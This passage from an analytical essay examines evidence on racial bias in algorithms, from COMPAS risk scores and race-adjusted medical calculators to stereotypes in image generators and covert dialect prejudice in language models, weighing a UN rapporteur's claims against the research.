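If *p* differs between groups and *v* does not, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal miss rates unless the score flags no one by mistake. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17 percent while keeping 60 percent of flags correct, the score could flag only about 214 people in that group. It would then identify 26 percent of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60 percent of group B's.

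This is good support for the view that no design choice is neutral, if "neutral" means equal results across groups. A designer who makes one result equal makes another unequal, and the choice affects who is harmed. But the same mathematics weakens the inference Ashwini K.P. invites, that a false positive rate almost twice as high for Black defendants is enough to show that the tool is biased. A score that treated the evidence about everyone alike could produce the same gap.

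It doesn't show that the tool is harmless either. Chouldechova analyzes the effect of giving longer penalties to defendants labeled high-risk. If the label added a year in jail, then on ProPublica's figures, among defendants who were not going to be rearrested, Black defendants would serve about 11 weeks more on average than white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

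*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The shares in the bottom row of the ProPublica table are therefore probably too high, but the error had little effect on the false positive rates and doesn't settle the argument.

More seriously, both sides counted arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will overstate the risk Black defendants pose, just as the health algorithm understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer's team could check costs against diagnoses, but nobody has a comparable record of undetected crime, so Northpointe can show at most that COMPAS was fair as a predictor of arrest.

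### Race as an input and race as a check

The childbirth calculator in the 2024 report is a hard case because its designers did take race into account. American clinicians used it to estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. Two correction factors gave Black and Hispanic women lower estimates than white women with similar characteristics. Ashwini K.P. warns that this could have discouraged clinicians from offering these women a vaginal birth and so led to more caesareans, but she doesn't say how often it did. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a similar adjustment in a formula for kidney function. The adjustment made Black people's kidneys appear healthier than those of otherwise similar white people, which could have kept some Black patients from getting transplants.

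Ashwini K.P.'s objection to the calculator is compatible with her rejection of "colour-blind" regulation, because a regulator can pay attention to race without letting an algorithm use it as an input. The health-spending algorithm did not use patients' race, and the researchers could discover its bias only because the hospital had recorded race separately. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the fairest of three targets in the health-spending data from a sample of just 1,024 patients, but the sample had to be balanced by race. Ashwini K.P. asks governments to invest in data broken down by race, with self-identification and privacy safeguards, and a regulator could follow that advice and still ban the calculator's correction factors.

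It is harder to say when an algorithm *should* use data on race. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in favour. Suppose racial bias leads teachers to write weaker recommendation letters for some college applicants. Only an algorithm that has data on race can learn that these students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them.

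The example works because the bias is in an input, the letters, while the target, college grades, is assumed to be sound. With health spending, the bias was in the target. An algorithm given race as an input could have learned that Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients and given Black patients even lower scores.

The calculator's adjustment for race may or may not have been justified. If clinicians turned to surgery sooner when the patient was Black or Hispanic, the records of "successful" births partly reflected the clinicians' behaviour, and the correction factors turned that behaviour into a prediction about the women. If the difference had some other cause that the calculator did not measure, removing race could make its estimates less accurate for the women the change was meant to help. Ashwini K.P. makes a plausible case that the factors did harm, but she does not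 discuss these possibilities or offer a general test for when an adjustment for race is wrong.

### Developers' backgrounds

Ashwini K.P. writes that designers' backgrounds or perspectives may lead them to build unconscious racial bias into their algorithms, and that a lack of consultation reportedly makes the industry's lack of diversity worse. She asks companies to consult marginalised groups and train developers on implicit bias, but does not ask them to change whom they hire.

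In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the claim about backgrounds on about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of details found on a job application, and the researchers tested the algorithms on 20,000 new people. They randomly gave some engineers representative training data and the rest data with realistic gaps. Some of those with the flawed data also received a reminder about algorithmic bias, and others received the reminder and a plain guide to correcting the gaps.

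Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort when they had it. The researchers found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. The reminder improved accuracy, but mostly by making the predictions less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it. These results are discouraging for implicit-bias training but more encouraging for practical instruction, if companies can get engineers to use it.

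The experiment provides less evidence about race than its headline result suggests. Only about 5 percent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, and the test for discrimination changed applicants' gender, not their race. The researchers also fixed the target in advance, so no engineer could object that maths scores were the wrong thing to predict, whereas in the health-spending case the choice of target caused the harm.

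Cowgill and colleagues found an advantage in mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make similar errors. Averaging two people's predictions removes more error when their mistakes differ. If two sets of predictions have equally large errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them multiplies the squared error by (1 + *r*)/2. With hypothetical correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, the squared error would fall by 10 percent and 40 percent respectively. This works even if everyone on the team is equally biased. But the researchers calculated the gain by combining algorithms that engineers had written separately, while a real team usually debates its choices and builds a single product.

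A newer experiment looked at an earlier stage, when a team decides what a system should do. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) had 27 pairs of software students rank 24 proposed features for an AI that would help a bank approve loans. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member rejected unfair features more consistently than the other pairs. The task is closer to the kind of choice that concerns Ashwini K.P., but the study was small, the participants were student volunteers, and the researchers compared pairs by sexual orientation, not race.

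Other recent work mostly reports what people in the industry think. Practitioners in the case study *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) identified teams of people with similar backgrounds as a warning sign of bias, and *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) concludes that diversity "might help reduce" bias by bringing in people who question assumptions. Ashwini K.P.'s "may" is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports. Neither experiment tested whether a racially mixed team, or a consultation with the people affected, would have rejected a target like health spending. Someone who had struggled to get medical care would probably see the problem sooner, but that person would need to take part in choosing the target and have enough influence to change it.

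### Opaque systems and proof of discrimination

Someone who wants a remedy for bias has to prove it, however it got into the system. Ashwini K.P. thinks that automated decisions leave courts less evidence than human ones do. A system can find patterns that nobody programmed it to use, so the people who rely on it may be unable to explain its decisions. Contracts and intellectual property law also often keep outsiders from inspecting it.

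Kleinberg and colleagues are much less confident about the evidence from human decisions, because someone accused of discrimination may lie or may not know why they chose one applicant over another. The researchers accept that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but they think investigators don't need to. An investigator can change one detail of an application and run the algorithm again to see whether the answer changes, which is impossible with a human manager. The investigator can also look up which data the designers supplied and which target they chose. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) similarly argues that examining human decision-makers through testimony and bias tests is almost certainly more expensive than examining a model.

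The disagreement is largely about access. Ashwini K.P. has in mind a person facing a system whose data, target and workings are secret. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the law requires the developer to store all of these and let others experiment with them. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

The two best-known cases fall between these extremes. Reporters used a public records request to obtain COMPAS scores for 18,610 people, which was enough to show unequal errors. They could not establish the cause because, according to ProPublica, Northpointe disclosed some of the factors in its formula but kept the calculations secret. Obermeyer and colleagues had the health algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as data on the patients' later health, so they could trace the bias to the use of cost as the target. They note that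 researchers without that access can only guess at the mechanism.

Ashwini K.P. recommends "full transparency about automated decision-making processes, including rights of access to information". If a company could satisfy that by handing over a list of factors, as Northpointe did, a defendant still could not prove much. Defendants would gain far more from a right to have an independent expert run the system on altered cases, together with a duty on developers to keep their training data.

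## Generative AI and racial stereotypes

Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video resembling its training data. It is easier to test than a court's risk score, because anyone can type in requests and count what comes back, while researchers testing a risk score need access that the developer may refuse. Ashwini K.P.'s 2024 report cites no study of stereotyped text or images, though she writes that generative models "mimic the patterns in and characteristics of" their training data. If those data come from a racist society, as she argues, the models should reproduce its stereotypes. That prediction is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from other people's work.

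### Disinformation, languages and cheating detectors

Most of what she writes about generative AI concerns other harms. Gulf Times reported that in Doha in May 2025 she repeated her warning about AI-generated disinformation, saying that people can use deepfakes to impersonate others and interfere with democratic processes. This harm, like other deliberate misuse, is compatible with the view that technology is a neutral tool.

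Her point about languages fits her thesis better, because nobody needs to intend the harm. She writes that only a handful of the world's roughly 6,000 languages have enough good data to train a model, and that multilingual models do worse than English ones. Schools that rely on these models could therefore disadvantage some students. The harm would be racial only to the extent that language correlates with race, since Faroese, whose speakers are mostly white, is short of training data too. She says that the effects "may" differ by race, which seems right.

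She is equally cautious about the tools that schools use to catch students who submit AI-written work. She writes that these "may contain algorithmic bias", citing a Brookings Institution article and a Guardian piece about an accused student. Stronger evidence was available in a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays, but very few essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words.

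The problem is avoidable. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues trained their own detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Both studies compared students by language background, so neither shows whether detectors are biased against, for example, Black students who grew up speaking English.

### How a model can exaggerate a pattern

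Suppose that 75 percent of the engineers in a model's training images are men. A model that copies this frequency will draw men 75 percent of the time, while one that always picks the likeliest option will draw nothing but men. Many text generators work somewhere in between, using a setting called temperature. The program raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, a 75 percent option becomes

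0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90 percent.

The minority option falls from 25 to 10 percent, although nobody has added any prejudice.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found the same drop in Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data are public, but they traced it to a difference between the training captions and their own prompts. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent of those the model generated. Many of the captions stated the person's gender, which people are more likely to mention when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68 percent of female mechanics and 30 percent of male ones. The researchers' prompts left gender out, and among engineers in the training images whose captions also did so, only 10 percent were women, the same share as in the generated images.

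A study of AI-generated images measured gender bias amplification across 62 occupations as how much further the generated images were from a 50–50 split between men and women than the training images were. Amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points, but fell to 4.35 when the prompts were compared only with similar captions that did not mention gender. Something similar could happen with race if people write "Black engineer" more readily than "white engineer", though the study did not test this. The explanation matters to a developer looking for a fix, but a user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten sees the same skewed results whatever the cause.

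### Tests of image generators

In an early study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 Stable Diffusion portraits for each of ten occupations. By their measure, 99 percent of the software developers were white, compared with 56 percent in the American workforce. Requests for "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and most still had darker skin when the researchers asked for a poor *white* person. The 99 percent figure calls for some caution because the researchers classified the portraits with CLIP, a model that links images with text and is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so the measurement was not independent of the system being measured.

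*Stable Bias*, a larger 2023 study by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, tested three image generators on 146 occupations. The researchers made reference images from prompts that named ethnic groups, sorted them into 24 clusters, and checked which cluster each occupational portrait most resembled, instead of assigning a race to each imaginary face. The table gives the share of portraits that fell into clusters associated with the word "Black" or similar terms.

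| Occupations | Black share of US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest Black workers | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Middle fifth | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Fifth with the most Black workers | 22.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows was narrower in all three generators than the 17.4 points in the workforce, so on average they did not exaggerate the link between race and occupation. In DALL·E 2 the gap almost vanished, and that system's main fault was leaving Black people out of nearly every kind of job. Averages over dozens of occupations can hide strong stereotypes about a few, so this does not refute Bianchi and colleagues, but it suggests that underrepresentation and stereotyping are separate problems. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) also found too few Black people in occupational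 portraits, where they made up 9 percent of Midjourney's images, 5 percent of Stable Diffusion's and 2 percent of DALL·E 2's, against 12.6 percent of American workers.

The DALL·E 2 results are odd, because OpenAI had announced a fix for diversity in July 2022, and Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones when they asked DALL·E for people in various occupations. Luccioni and colleagues used the system through its API and could not tell whether the fix was active, so it may not have been. They also mention that OpenAI had earlier made the bias worse by filtering explicit images out of the training data, a choice with no obvious connection to race.

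In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five later generators with plain prompts and with prompts that asked for diversity. These are their results for chief executives.

| Generator | Plain prompt: Asian / Black / white | Diversity requested: Asian / Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 80 / 10 / 10% | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 89 / 11 / 0% |
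| FLUX.1-dev | 0 / 0 / 100% | 20 / 20 / 60% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 / 0 / 100% | 50 / 50 / 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 10 / 0 / 90% | 50 / 20 / 30% |

Each result rests on only ten images, and the percentages leave out people whom the annotators placed in other groups. A generator that produced white executives 75% of the time would still produce all ten white in about one of every 18 sets. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the largest swings, such as Stable Diffusion XL Turbo generating only white nurses from the plain prompt and only Black nurses when prompted for diversity.

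Raza and colleagues call this overcorrection. It may arise partly because a portrait of one person can't be diverse. A generator that handles each request separately might follow the instruction by drawing someone who isn't white every time, and the ten pictures would then be as uniform as before.

### Prejudice about dialect

Language models can pass a test for racism that names a race but fail one that only hints at it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. Some of the texts were 2,019 tweets paired with translations, with "be so happy" in one version, for example, and "is so happy" in the other.

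When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives as their strongest associations, but their strongest associations with writers of African American English were all negative. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 and 22.8 percent respectively. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are evidence of prejudice in the models but not of how much it would change a real verdict. A general dislike of non-standard writing is an unlikely explanation, because tests with Appalachian English and with random errors did not account for the result.

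Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to remove offensive answers. Hofmann and colleagues write that this practice widens the gap between open and hidden prejudice. In their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the gap widened because the open attitudes improved while the hidden ones did not change significantly. They think this happens because developers know to look for open racism, but the usual training examples don't teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. This gives some support to Ashwini K.P.'s claim that people overlook bias because they assume technology is neutral, although the mistake here is narrower, since developers did check for racism but used a test that missed this form of it.

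Later work found a similar gap without using dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study by Bai and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes. The same models showed significant bias on indirect tests, most severely about race, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones.

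Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same paired tweets. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the standard version more favourably, and the gap was larger when both versions were shown together, although other LLaMA models did not show this increase consistently. When an employer asks a model to rank applicants, the task is more like the side-by-side test than the isolated one.

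Labeling the dialect of each tweet made the models' bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more positive when race was explicit, but they asked about African Americans in general, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and added a label. A model may have learned to describe a group positively and still respond negatively to a sentence in its dialect.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to Nigeria. They put 260 sentences into four kinds of English and measured how likely ten openly available models were to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. They conclude from the negative adjectives that the models penalised African American English and Nigerian Pidgin about equally. But positive adjectives also became more likely for Pidgin, and subtracting the change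 in positive adjectives from the change in negative ones gives a different result.

| Variety, compared with Standard American English | Tenant | Neighbour | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +0.25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a value of +0.25 means that negative adjectives became roughly 28 percent more likely relative to positive ones. On this measure the prejudice against African American English is clear, and most of the apparent penalty for Pidgin disappears. The models gave both "loud" and "quiet" a higher probability for a Pidgin-speaking roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. Some individual words are harder to dismiss. "Corrupt", for example, became 68 percent more likely for Pidgin-speaking tenants, in line with a familiar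 slur against Nigerians.

Abdullah and Orji also write that the models penalised speakers of Nigerian Standard English as neighbours and roommates. The figures don't support this. The overall average fell mainly because negative adjectives became less likely. Even this apparent preference for the variety is doubtful, because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which two native speakers then checked, and models may favour text like their own. All the effects are small. Replacing a speaker who likes red with one who likes blue changed the scores only modestly less than changing the dialect did.

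Tests of caste bias are also relevant to the UN racism convention, because the committee that monitors it has interpreted "descent" to include caste since 2002, though India disagrees. The 2024 report does not discuss caste bias in AI, which is surprising given its author's work for Dalit rights. In October 2025 Nilesh Christopher reported in MIT Technology Review that GPT-5 chose the stereotyped caste 76 percent of the time when filling the gaps in 105 sentences about Indian society. The test offered a choice between "Dalit" and "Brahmin" to complete descriptions of, for example, a clever man or a sewage cleaner. Choosing at random would have given about 50 percent. Refusing to choose would have been better still, and the older GPT-4o did so more often.

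### The Gemini images and the argument about neutrality

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning was meant to correct one kind of falsehood, but it produced another by making a racist army look racially mixed.

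The mistake doesn't show that correcting stereotypes is misguided. Historical facts limit how a German soldier in 1943 can be accurately depicted, while a request for "a chief executive" leaves race open. The developer could make the racial mix of the images match the American workforce, the world's population or the training data, or could show every group equally often. Each choice would produce different pictures, and none is neutral in the sense of being value-free.

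The US government took a different view in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites altered images of popes, Vikings and America's founders as an example of the problem. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these requirements into contracts. The order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that developers should not build into a model's answers. Ashwini K.P. considers an understanding of systemic racism necessary for fairness and wants governments to base AI regulation on it, whereas the order treats the concept as a source of bias.

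Ashwini's position need not conflict with the order over the images of German soldiers, since she never asks for false history, but the two would conflict over images of chief executives. The order's objection to manipulating racial representation assumes that there is an unmanipulated result to return to. But with a plain prompt, DALL·E 3 drew mostly Asian executives and Imagen 4.0 drew only white ones. Leaving the generators alone would preserve whatever mixture their data and earlier design choices had produced.

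Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it, for instance by having a model decline a question or present several reasonable views. These methods apply only partly to race. Google's pause was a form of declining, but it stopped accurate pictures as well as false ones. A single portrait can't present several views, though a set of four could, and a generator could also ask the user what they want. Still, their argument improves on the claim that technology is never neutral by adding that some systems can be closer to neutral than others.

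It is easier to say what "closer to neutral" would mean for dialect. If two sentences have the same meaning, a model should not rate one writer as less intelligent or more likely to be guilty. Kondapally and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B towards that goal by teaching it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model scored the tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.
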